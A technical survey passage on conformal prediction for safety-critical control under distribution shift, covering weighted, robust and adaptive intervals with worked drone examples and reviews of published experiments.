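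The two-run example is also less decisive than Coppola and Mazo suggest. One possible rule is to report that q is between 0 and δ if at least one run was safe, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. If q is at most δ, the reported range always contains it. If q is larger, the range contains it only when both runs fail, which has probability q², more than δ². The rule therefore meets Coppola and Mazo's definition of a valid interval with confidence δ². The engineer's mistake is to treat 9% as the probability that this one reported range is right, when it is the minimum rate at which the rule gives correct ranges over repeated calibrations.

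Vincent and colleagues remark that conformal prediction leads to the Clopper–Pearson limit when each run either fails or succeeds. Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved this. The remark is defensible if an engineer applies the conformal test to every candidate value of q and keeps the values that the test doesn't reject. The largest value kept is then the Clopper–Pearson limit. A single test at one fixed level, as in the two-run example, gives a cruder answer. It is unclear whether any of the criticised groups has replied or issued a correction. The objection appears unchanged in a listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where the named authors are Coppola and Espinosa.

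The binomial limit is simpler for an engineer who only wants a failure rate, but it is easy to misuse when comparing controllers. If engineers test 20 controllers and deploy the one with the lowest limit, they favour a controller that was lucky in testing. Vincent and colleagues show that 20 separate limits, each with 95% confidence, guarantee only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, confidence in the selected controller's limit. To restore 95% confidence, they replace the allowed error probability β = 0.05 with $1-(1-\beta)^{1/20}$, about 0.0026. This raises the limit for a controller with no failures in 300 runs from about 1% to about 2%.

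The limit also applies only to the distribution that produced the test runs. If the total variation distance between the simulator and the deployment site could reach ε = 0.05, a 1% limit established in simulation allows a failure probability of up to 6% on site.

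## Correcting the interval before deployment

Engineers who expect a shift can widen the interval before the first real flight. If they can estimate how the inputs will differ in deployment, they can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment. If they know only that the shift is at most ε in size, they can choose a higher-ranked score to allow for the worst shift of that size.

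### Weighting the calibration runs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, consider shifts that change how often each input u occurs but not how the outcome y depends on u. A windier site is an example, provided that a given wind affects the drone there as it does in the simulator. The correction uses the likelihood ratio w(u), the probability density of u in deployment divided by its density in calibration. Each run receives a share of the total weight:

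$$p_i = \frac{w(u^{(i)})}{w(u^{(0)}) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w(u^{(j)})}$$

The new run, with input $u^{(0)}$, has a share $p_0$ as well. Nobody knows its score yet, so the method treats that score as infinite. C is the smallest calibration score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − δ:

$$C = \min\Big\{c \in \{R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(K)}\} : \sum_{i:\, R^{(i)} \le c} p_i \ge 1-\delta\Big\}$$

If the cumulative share is still below the required coverage level at the largest score, C is infinite. With equal weights, every share is 1/(K + 1), and the formula reduces to the ordinary rank.

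The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we see all K + 1 runs without knowing which is the new one. Each is equally likely to be the new run if there is no shift, but if deployment makes some inputs more likely, runs with those inputs are more likely to be the new one. This probability is proportional to w(u), so run i is the new run with probability $p_i$. The new score is therefore at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

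Suppose that 10 of 100 calibration flights were windy, that half of the deployed flights will be, and that δ = 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a windy flight and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a calm one. Only their relative size matters, so we can give each calm flight a weight of 1 and each windy flight a weight of 9. Suppose also that the windy flights had errors of 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0 m, and that every calm flight had an error below 1.1 m.

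Without weights, C is the 91st smallest score, 1.1 m. This is the smallest of the ten windy errors, so on average C covers only 1/11 of new windy flights. If it covers all calm flights, coverage in deployment is about 55%. With weights, the calm and windy calibration flights each have a total weight of 90, or 180 in all. A calm new flight raises the total to 181, and C is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of that, or 162.9. The calm flights and the eight smallest windy errors add up to 162, and the ninth windy error brings the sum to 171, so C is 1.9 m. A windy new flight raises the required weight to 170.1, which is still below 171, so C is again 1.9 m. This covers about 9/11 of windy flights and 91% of all deployed flights.

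The gain in coverage comes at the cost of relying on fewer runs. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective number of runs:

$$\hat K = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(u^{(i)})\big)^2}{\sum_i w(u^{(i)})^2}$$

In the example this is 180²/900 = 36, so the 100 flights are worth about 36. If 99 flights had weight 1 and one had weight 99, they would be worth about four, and that one flight would nearly determine C. The new run's own weight can also be too large. In the example, a storm run with a weight above 20 would make up more than 10% of the total weight, so C would be infinite. An infinite C is reasonable here because the calibration flights contain so little evidence about storms.

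Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some inputs became more common, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true likelihood ratios raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift, and the drop in the effective number of runs explained all of the extra variation.

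The true ratios are rarely available outside such an experiment, so the same test also included estimated ratios. Estimating them requires inputs from deployment but no outcomes. A classifier is trained to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives input u a probability $\hat p(u)$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $\hat p(u)/(1-\hat p(u))$. Average coverage was 91.0% with each of the two kinds of classifier tested.

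This estimate becomes unreliable when the input has many variables. Even with five, one of the classifiers sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input having come from deployment, which gives an infinite weight, so the experimenters capped its probabilities at 0.99. A classifier given camera images could probably separate simulated from real ones almost perfectly, and the weights would then be useless. For shifts that start in a simple variable, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the weights from that variable alone. If two sites differ only in how often each wind speed occurs, engineers can use wind speed and ignore the images.

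Weighting also fails if the relationship between input and outcome changes. For example, worn motors change the drone's path in the same wind, and reweighting flights made with new motors would not reveal this. In the reverse case, the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. A variant of the method handles this case by weighting runs by outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits the variant to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

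### How much coverage a drift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights that engineers fix in advance, without looking at the data. Run i gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the new run gets weight 1, and C is the weighted quantile as before. Their theorem limits the loss of coverage for any joint distribution of the runs:

$$\mathrm{Prob}(R^{(0)} \le C) \;\ge\; 1-\delta-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i}$$

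$d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the ordered list of all K + 1 runs and the distribution of the same list with run i and the new run swapped. If the runs are exchangeable, $d_i$ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the runs are independent and the distributions of run i and the new run are a total variation distance $\varepsilon_i$ apart, $d_i$ is at most $2\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_i^2$.

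The theorem supports giving recent runs more weight. Suppose that a drone's motors wear down so that a flight made n flights ago is at distance 0.001n from the next flight. With 200 past flights and equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 20 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by 0.98 for each flight back in time reduces the possible loss to about 9 points. A factor of 0.9 reduces it to 1.8 points, but leaves so little past data to use that the new run holds 10% of the total weight, which makes C infinite for any δ below 0.10.

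Barber and colleagues applied such weights to records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage of the ordinary intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. Fixed weights preserve the coverage guarantee if the runs are exchangeable, but errors in weights estimated from inputs can reduce coverage even when nothing has shifted.

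The bound's usefulness depends on how well the engineer knows the distances, and the bound can be loose. If all 199 calibration runs come from one simulator and the new run comes from a distribution 0.05 away in total variation, the bound allows coverage to fall by 9.7 percentage points. The loss is at most 5 points, because C depends only on the calibration runs and, by the definition of total variation, moving to deployment can lower the probability that the new score is at most C by no more than 0.05.

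### Allowing for any shift up to a given size

An engineer who accepts ε = 0.05 can compensate for those 5 points in advance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed this correction, known as robust conformal prediction, for a broad family of distances called f-divergences. An f-divergence compares how likely each run is in deployment and in calibration:

$$D_f(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_0) = \int f\!\left(\frac{d\mathcal{D}}{d\mathcal{D}_0}\right) d\mathcal{D}_0$$

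The fraction is the likelihood ratio of a run. The function f is convex and equals zero when the ratio is 1, so the divergence is zero if nothing has shifted. Different choices of f weight changes in the ratio differently. Choosing $f(z) = \tfrac12|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance, $f(z) = z\log z$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ the chi-squared divergence. The ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions $\mathcal{D}$ with $D_f(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_0) \le \varepsilon$, and the corrected interval must reach its target coverage for every distribution in it.

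That looks like an enormous search, but only one event matters, whether the score is at most C. Suppose this event has probability β in calibration and z in deployment. The smallest z that any distribution in the ball permits is

$$g(\beta) = \inf\Big\{z \in [0,1] : \beta f\Big(\frac{z}{\beta}\Big) + (1-\beta) f\Big(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\Big) \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The two terms are the costs of changing the probability inside and outside the interval. For total variation, each term equals ½|z − β|. Their sum is |z − β|, which must be at most ε, so

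$$g(\beta) = \max(0,\; \beta-\varepsilon).$$

To keep a coverage of 1 − δ after the shift, the engineer needs 1 − δ + ε before it. The calibration score with rank p covers another calibration-type run with probability p/(K + 1), or slightly more if scores tie. After the shift, at least p/(K + 1) − ε remains. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

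which corresponds to the quantile level (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε) among the K calibration scores.

With K = 199 and δ = 0.10, C is the score with rank 200 × 0.90 = 180 if there is no shift. With ε = 0.05 it is the score with rank 200 × 0.95 = 190. A finite C requires p to be at most K, and solving (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε) ≤ K for K gives

$$K \ge \frac{1-\delta+\varepsilon}{\delta-\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows how quickly the requirement grows for δ = 0.10.

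| Assumed shift ε | Rank of C among 199 scores | Minimum K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 184 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.09 | 198 | 99 |
| 0.099 | C is infinite | 999 |
| 0.10 or more | C is infinite | no K is enough |

The increase in the interval's width depends on the largest errors. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, raising the level from 90% to 95% widens the interval by about 19%, and raising it from 90% to 99% widens it by about 57%. The increase is greater if a few runs have very large errors.

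More data cannot help once ε reaches δ, the permitted failure probability. A total variation distance of ε allows a share ε of deployed runs to have errors of any size, including errors that never occurred in calibration. If that share is as large as δ, no finite C is safe. Bounding each time step separately makes the limit on ε much stricter. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) points out that splitting δ over the steps of a forecast would require ε to be below δ divided by the number of steps. For δ = 0.05 and 50 steps, that is 0.001. Using a single score per run, such as the largest scaled error, keeps the limit at 0.05.

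Zhao and colleagues use the correction in runtime monitors, and Hashemi and colleagues use it for flowpipes. Both take the total variation formula from the theorem in *Robust Validation*, but that theorem covers only functions f that eventually grow faster than any multiple of z, which rules out total variation. The formula is still correct, because the rank argument above proves it without the theorem.

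### From runs to scores

The correction needs a limit on how far the distribution of scores shifts, but engineers usually think about how the runs differ. The data-processing inequality relates these two shifts, because it states that applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot increase the f-divergence between them. For total variation, this holds because every event about the score, such as "the error is above 1 m", is also an event about the run. The largest difference in probability over score events therefore cannot exceed the largest difference over run events. If the run distributions are within ε of each other, the score distributions are too, whatever predictor and score the engineer uses.

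The distribution of scores can shift less than the distribution of the runs they are computed from, and this often helps. In one of their 2023 experiments, Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that moves a box. In calibration, the box starts at a random point in a square with sides of 0.2 m. In deployment, the square is shifted by 1 cm in both directions. The two squares overlap on 90.25% of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting-point distributions is 0.0975, and the distance between the distributions of full runs is at least as large. For the scores, Zhao and colleagues estimated distances of only 0.051 in one set of tests and at most 0.076 in another. The guarantee depends only on the distance between the score distributions, so using this smaller value gives a tighter interval.

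The same example shows a limit of f-divergences. About 10% of the deployed starting points had zero probability in calibration, so the likelihood ratio is infinite there, and the paper's formal definition excludes such cases. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences between the two sets of runs would be infinite, so no ball of finite radius would contain the deployment distribution. Total variation can still handle such cases if it is defined by comparing the probabilities of events, because the probability of a new kind of run then counts toward ε.

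### Other ways to measure a shift

The choice of distance decides which shifts an interval can withstand. Going from 10% to 50% windy flights is a total variation distance of 0.4, so with δ = 0.10 no finite bound exists. The chi-squared divergence of the same change is 0.89, and for that distance

$$g(\beta) = \max\big(0,\; \beta-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\beta(1-\beta)}\big).$$

Setting this equal to 0.90 gives β ≈ 0.995. With K = 199, C is the largest calibration score, so the interval is wide but finite. The bound is finite because the chi-squared ball includes distributions in which windy flights are more common but excludes those containing flights unlike any in calibration. An ε of 0.05 therefore means something different for each distance.

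f-divergences also ignore how far an error moves. In the steady-wind example, the total variation distance is 0.2, so for δ = 0.05 the correction gives no finite bound. Yet raising C by the 0.2 m that the wind adds to every error would restore the coverage completely. If the original errors had all lain within a band 0.1 m wide, the same wind would produce a distance of 1, the maximum.

The Wasserstein distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Hashemi and colleagues mention it as an alternative but build their method on f-divergences. A limit on the Wasserstein distance still gives a bound on the scores. If the scores move by at most 0.01 m on average, then at most 5% of them can move by more than 0.2 m, since otherwise the average would be higher. With K = 199 and δ = 0.10, the engineer can take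 the score with rank 190, which allows for the 5%, and add 0.2 m to cover the movement of the rest.

A two-parameter version of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance expresses both allowances, letting a share ε of runs change arbitrarily and all others move by at most η. The bound is the score at the corrected rank plus η. This suits a drone that has slightly miscalibrated sensors on every flight and occasionally meets something the simulator left out. In the steady-wind example, setting η = 0.2 m and ε = 0 raises C from 0.95 m to 1.15 m and gives exactly 95% coverage.

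| Distance | What it allows | Runs impossible in calibration | Limit on runs also limits scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | any change in a share ε of runs | allowed | always |
| Chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler | known kinds of run become more or less common | excluded | always |
| Wasserstein | many small changes or a few large ones | allowed | if the score does not magnify changes |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | a small change in every run and any change in a few | allowed | if the score does not magnify changes |

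The condition in the last column can be hard to meet with a neural network. If a 1 cm change in a run can change the score by 30 cm, a 1 cm limit on the runs becomes a 30 cm limit on the scores. Engineers can avoid the problem by stating η for the scores directly.

Using a single ball can also discard what the engineer knows about the shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes the method of Cauchois and colleagues for treating a change in the inputs and a change in how outcomes depend on them as one joint shift, and proposes handling them separately to improve efficiency. Suppose the new site has more wind and the motors are also slightly worn. A total variation ball large enough for both needs an ε of at least 0.4. If the engineer can estimate the wind frequencies, weights can correct for the change in wind, and the worst-case allowance only has to cover the motor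 wear.

### Where ε comes from

Every guarantee in the second group depends on ε, whose true value cannot be determined from the calibration runs. In the robot-arm tests, Zhao and colleagues simulated 800 calibration runs and 800 deployment runs, computed the scores, fitted a smooth density to each set and estimated ε as the distance between the two densities. An earlier test in the same paper used 1,000 runs of each kind from a simplified aircraft example, in which the altitude noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. The estimated shift was 0.142. With the paper's most direct score, only the corrected bound reached the 80% target.

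This procedure is hard to justify as a way to choose ε for a real deployment. An engineer with 800 deployment runs could calibrate on them directly, without assuming anything about the shift. For δ = 0.20, four such runs are enough for a finite C. The estimate is also imprecise. With 800 runs on each side, the difference between the two observed frequencies of an event that happens about half the time has a standard error of 0.025, about half of the estimated 0.051. The theorem requires an upper bound, and an estimate can fall below the true value.

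Zhao and colleagues say that they estimated ε only to validate their algorithms, and that in practice engineers can treat it as a tuning parameter, as they do in robust control. In their 2025 extension, they add that ε is often not known exactly beforehand. Treating ε this way is reasonable if the engineer reports the result as a tolerance. Suppose a planner can cope with forecast errors of up to 1 m, and 194 of 199 calibration scores are below that. With δ = 0.10, the plan tolerates a shift of 194/200 − 0.90 = 0.07. The engineer can then claim that the failure probability stays within 10% for shifts of up to 0.07, and others can judge whether that limit is believable.

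Cauchois and colleagues show that coverage declines gradually when the true shift exceeds the assumed one. When shift is measured in total variation, each 0.01 of excess lowers coverage by at most one percentage point. If the true shift in the example were 0.10, the failure probability could reach 13%.

It is hard to judge whether 0.07 is believable because total variation has no physical unit. It can be read as saying that engineers could pair real runs with simulated ones so that at most 7% of the pairs have different scores. That may be plausible if real flights differ from simulated ones only when a person walks into the test area. It is implausible if every real flight has a small steady error, in which case η is the better parameter.

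Evidence from machine learning suggests that shifts are often too large for this correction. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks and followed the original procedures to avoid a shift. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by more than 11 on the other. A fall of 11 points means a total variation distance of at least 0.11, which exceeds a δ of 0.10. For the robot policy π0, the drop in success when the arm started in a different pose implies a distance of at least 0.876 between runs. The distance between forecast errors could be smaller, but it would have to be measured.

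Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to choose ε without deployment data. They call it well motivated "but still heuristic". The method searches the calibration data for groups of similar inputs with unusually large scores, ignoring groups below a chosen size. One version tries many random directions in the input space. Another fits a regression to find the direction in which scores grow fastest. The method then raises C until coverage reaches the target in the worst group it found, and works out which ε would have produced the same C. For the drone, it might find the windy flights and raise C until the interval covers enough of them. The interval would then hold for any mixture of calm and windy flights.

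This method is a sensible minimum, since a system that fails on a known tenth of its calibration flights is not ready for a site where such flights may be common. But it can detect only variation that the calibration runs contain. If all those runs used new motors, the search cannot show the effect of worn ones. That requires some real runs at the new site. Even a few dozen, scored against the existing C, give a binomial limit on how often C fails there.

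## Correcting the interval during deployment

During a drone's flight, the error of each forecast becomes known within moments, and engineers can use those errors to adjust the interval without guessing ε. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule for doing this. The rule can treat every time step as a data point, even though the steps of one flight depend on one another, because its guarantee doesn't assume exchangeability or anything else about how the data arise. However, the guarantee covers only the share of misses over many steps.

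### The update rule

Adaptive conformal inference keeps δ as the target but computes C from a working level α, which it updates after every outcome.

1. Sort the scores from earlier steps and let $C_t$ be the score at quantile level $1-\alpha_t$. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0, $C_t$ is infinite. If $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the interval is empty.
2. Make the forecast and put a margin of $C_t$ around it.
3. Observe the true value. Set $\mathrm{err}_t$ to 1 if it lies outside the interval (a miss) and to 0 otherwise (a hit).
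4. Update the working level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\delta - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The engineer chooses a positive step size γ. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. If α starts at 0.1 and there are 199 earlier scores, C is the 180th smallest. A miss moves C up to the 189th smallest, and nine hits in a row bring it back. A miss rate of 10%, or one miss for every nine hits, therefore leaves α where it started.

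### Why the miss rate approaches the target

The working level α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because each update changes it by less than γ and any update made when α is outside the range from 0 to 1 moves it back toward that range. When α is below 0, the interval is infinite, so a miss is impossible and α rises. When α is above 1, the interval is empty, so a miss is certain and α falls.

Adding up the first T updates gives

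$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\delta-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\delta = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The left side is the difference between the observed miss rate and the target. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\delta\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

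For δ = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right side is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the miss rate over those 1,000 steps is between 8.1% and 11.9%. A tighter upper limit also holds, because the miss rate can exceed δ by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, which is 0.003 here. The number of misses is therefore between 81 and 103.

The derivation doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the wind changes every minute, the forecasts are terrible, or an opponent who knows C chooses each outcome. But it requires observing every outcome, so there is no update while a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked truck.

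### What a long-run rate permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A rule that issued nine infinite intervals and then an empty one would also miss exactly 10% of the time, but its intervals would be useless.

The bound also allows misses to occur in a row. Suppose the drone flies through calm air and has 180 hits in a row. With the same δ and γ, α climbs from 0.1 to 1.0 and the interval shrinks to almost nothing. If the drone then enters turbulence, it can miss 23 times in a row before α falls below zero. At 20 steps per second, the intervals are too narrow for more than a second, during the part of the flight where they matter most.

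The interval can also become infinite quickly. Three misses in a row at the start lower α from 0.1 to −0.035, and it stays negative for seven steps. The interval is infinite during those steps, so a planner that must avoid everywhere a pedestrian might be has no valid path.

The interval widens only after a miss, so the method suits errors that can happen often without doing harm. A forecast that puts a pedestrian 20 cm from their true position is usually harmless, and the planner has a wider margin at the next step. The method does not work when the error is a crash, because the first crash may end the flight before a wider interval can help. Engineers should apply it to forecast errors and rely on the planner to keep most misses from doing harm.

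Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive intervals on forecasts of daily volatility for 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage, and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. Coverage from fixed-level intervals sometimes fell well below the target, for example for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage from the adaptive intervals varied no more than expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss, so the misses did not cluster badly. This result depended on a score that divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without that scaling, coverage swung much more widely around 90%. A drone's forecast errors probably need scaling for wind in the same way.

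### Choosing the step size

A large γ makes the interval react quickly to a shift, but also makes it fluctuate when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With δ = 0.1, a fresh interval then becomes infinite after 23 misses in a row rather than three. The smaller γ also loosens the long-run bound, which allows a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 12.1% after 1,000 steps.

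Gibbs and Candès also studied an environment that changes according to a fixed random process. Under several further assumptions, they bounded the typical gap between the miss probability at a single step and δ. The best γ for this bound is proportional to the square root of the average change per step in the ideal working level, which supports using a larger γ where conditions change faster. But the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a single step. Even if the ideal level moves by only 0.0001 per step, the bound allows a typical gap of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than δ.

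Engineers rarely know how fast conditions will change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a method that updates the interval with several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently produced better coverage.

Keeping the miss count close to its target makes coverage less steady from step to step, even when the distribution does not shift. An ideal interval with exactly a 10% chance of a miss at every step would produce about 100,000 misses in a million steps, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 keeps the count within 19 of 100,000. It can do this only by widening the interval after unlucky misses and narrowing it after lucky hits.

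Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that no method can avoid this trade-off. If a method forces the miss rate towards δ faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ on every possible sequence, then on independent data its coverage at single steps must be less accurate than that of ordinary conformal prediction. If a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is acceptable, a method can match ordinary conformal prediction on independent data and still keep a long-run guarantee when conditions change. Their method uses the ordinary interval and overrides it only when the miss count would otherwise leave the allowed range. Another option is to decrease γ over time, which reduces the swings but slows the response to a shift late in deployment.

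### Planning around moving obstacles

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the adaptive interval in a planner. At each step, the planner forecasts where an obstacle will be and chooses a path whose distance from each forecast position is at least the required clearance plus C. It carries out the first command and then plans again. The drone can come too close only on a miss, so the long-run miss rate limits how often that happens.

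Gibbs and Candès left open how to handle forecasts several steps ahead, whose outcomes arrive late. A planner that has just made a six-step forecast needs a bound on its error, but the latest six-step forecast it can score is six steps old. Dixit and colleagues keep a separate working level for each number of steps ahead and update it with these old forecasts. If the obstacle has just begun to turn, errors from before the turn may be a poor guide to the next ones. The method's guarantee therefore covers only forecasts one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds in their simulations, although the planner looks ten steps ahead.

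The guarantee also requires the planner to find a valid path at every step, which is impossible when C is infinite. Dixit and colleagues therefore replace an infinite C with the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits on acceleration allow. This reintroduces an assumption about the obstacle, and the long-run bound fails if the assumed maximum error is too low.

A simulated drone tried to dodge a thrown frisbee 1,000 times for each of two values of δ. One alternative planner estimated the forecast uncertainty by resampling past errors (the bootstrap), and another used an extended Kalman filter, which treats the errors as normally distributed. The avoidance rates in the table include only runs in which the planner found a valid path.

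| δ | Source of the margin | Valid path found | Frisbee avoided, if path found | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 0.025 | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 0.025 | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 0.05 | Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 0.05 | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 0.05 | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

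Dixit and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the adaptive planner passes closest to the frisbee and so wastes the least space. The column of valid paths matters more for safety. The adaptive planner had no valid path in 16% to 19% of runs, compared with about 3% for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps in interval size when γ is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller for these cases.

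*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives a guarantee for the whole planning horizon. The controller adapts its model of the drone in flight, and the method bounds the remaining model error. If the horizon is one second and the controller plans every 0.1 seconds, the method keeps ten separate bounds and uses them in rotation. Each bound covers one full second. By the time its turn comes again, the score for that second is known, so each update compares the bound with the period it was meant to cover. The bounds learn more slowly, since each gets only one update per second instead of ten.

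Sensors measure the drone's state but not the disturbing force directly, so the score is the largest effect that the model error had on the state over any part of the horizon. Cherenson and Panagou assume that the error changes no faster than a known rate L, which lets them turn a bound C on this effect into a bound on the error at each moment. An error that reaches size d must have been large for some time before or after, and its accumulated effect is at least d²/(2L) if the horizon is long enough. So d is at most $\sqrt{2LC}$. This bound applies to every moment of the horizon, but the guarantee still holds only as a long-run average, and only if the controller always has a safe command available.

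### Counting the cost of a miss

The standard update is the same whether a drone strays 1 cm into a forbidden zone or 10 m. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their controller predicts a number that is positive inside the permitted region and negative outside it, and it chooses only commands for which the prediction is at least C. The system can then leave the region only on a miss. They replace $\mathrm{err}_t$ in the update with

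$$L_t = \mathrm{err}_t\,(1+b\,c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the violation, scaled from 0 to 1, and b sets how much the cost matters. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and b = 100, a harmless miss lowers α by 0.009, and nine hits undo it. A miss with a cost of 0.1 lowers α by 0.109, and it takes 109 hits to undo.

Summing the updates as before shows that the long-run average of $L_t$ is δ. In the long run, the share of steps outside the region is therefore at most δ, and the average cost per step is at most δ/b, or 0.001 in this example. An engineer can choose δ to limit how often steps fall outside the region, then choose b to limit the average cost.

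The proof requires that some command pass the test at every step, even when C equals the largest possible error. Wu and colleagues suggest that a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking or hovering can provide one. Assuming that such a command always exists removes much of the difficulty, because the drone could then stay safe by using only such commands. A drone that has already left the region may also have no command that brings it back in one step.

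Wu and colleagues tested the method in four simulated control problems whose dynamics changed over time, with 10,000 steps per run. They gave each controller a task that rewarded leaving the permitted region. The baselines were the standard adaptive rule, the related conformal PID method, and the same controller with C fixed at zero. Over ten random seeds with δ = 0.1, the cost-aware rule had fewer and less costly violations than every baseline in all four problems, but its task performance was slightly worse.

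A detailed comparison used a single seed on one problem, in which a car gains speed in a valley. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the two cost columns are multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | δ | Task cost | Average violation cost | Steps outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive | 0.1 | −2.06 | 3.76 | 5.98% |
| Conformal PID | 0.1 | −2.05 | 3.41 | 5.90% |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | −1.91 | 0.79 | 1.53% |
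| Standard adaptive | 0.01 | −1.94 | 0.23 | 0.89% |

For the same δ, the cost-aware rule is much safer than the standard rule. But the standard rule with δ = 0.01 beats the cost-aware rule with δ = 0.1 on all three measures, so an engineer could have got a better result with the standard rule by choosing a stricter target. The cost-aware rule also did not clearly make violations milder. With δ = 0.5, it left the region on 4.85% of steps, somewhat less often than the standard rule with δ = 0.1, but its average cost per violation was higher (0.085 compared with 0.063). These results come from one seed on one problem, so they are not conclusive. A fairer test would tune each method to the same violation frequency and then compare the costs.

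### Adjusting a safety filter

An infinite bound is less of a problem if the system has a fallback. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update to a safety filter. Such a filter usually replaces the main controller's command with one from a backup policy when a neural network's safety rating for the command falls below a fixed threshold. The paper's filter raises that threshold by C, which it computes from how much the network has recently overrated safety. When C is infinite, the backup policy takes over.

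They tested it on a simulated car that steers around obstacles using overhead images, with δ = 0.2 and 16 runs per condition. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the network's safety value fell below the required level.

| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
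| Steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did better in every condition and used the backup policy on about 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold. The formal guarantee explains little of this difference, because it allows violations on about 20% of steps in the long run, and even the car without a filter had violations on only about 3%.

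In a harder simulated driving task with movable obstacles, the car took 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000 with the fixed threshold, 36 with the adaptive threshold at δ = 0.2, and 20 with the adaptive threshold at δ = 0.1. Both filters also sharply reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive threshold at δ = 0.1.

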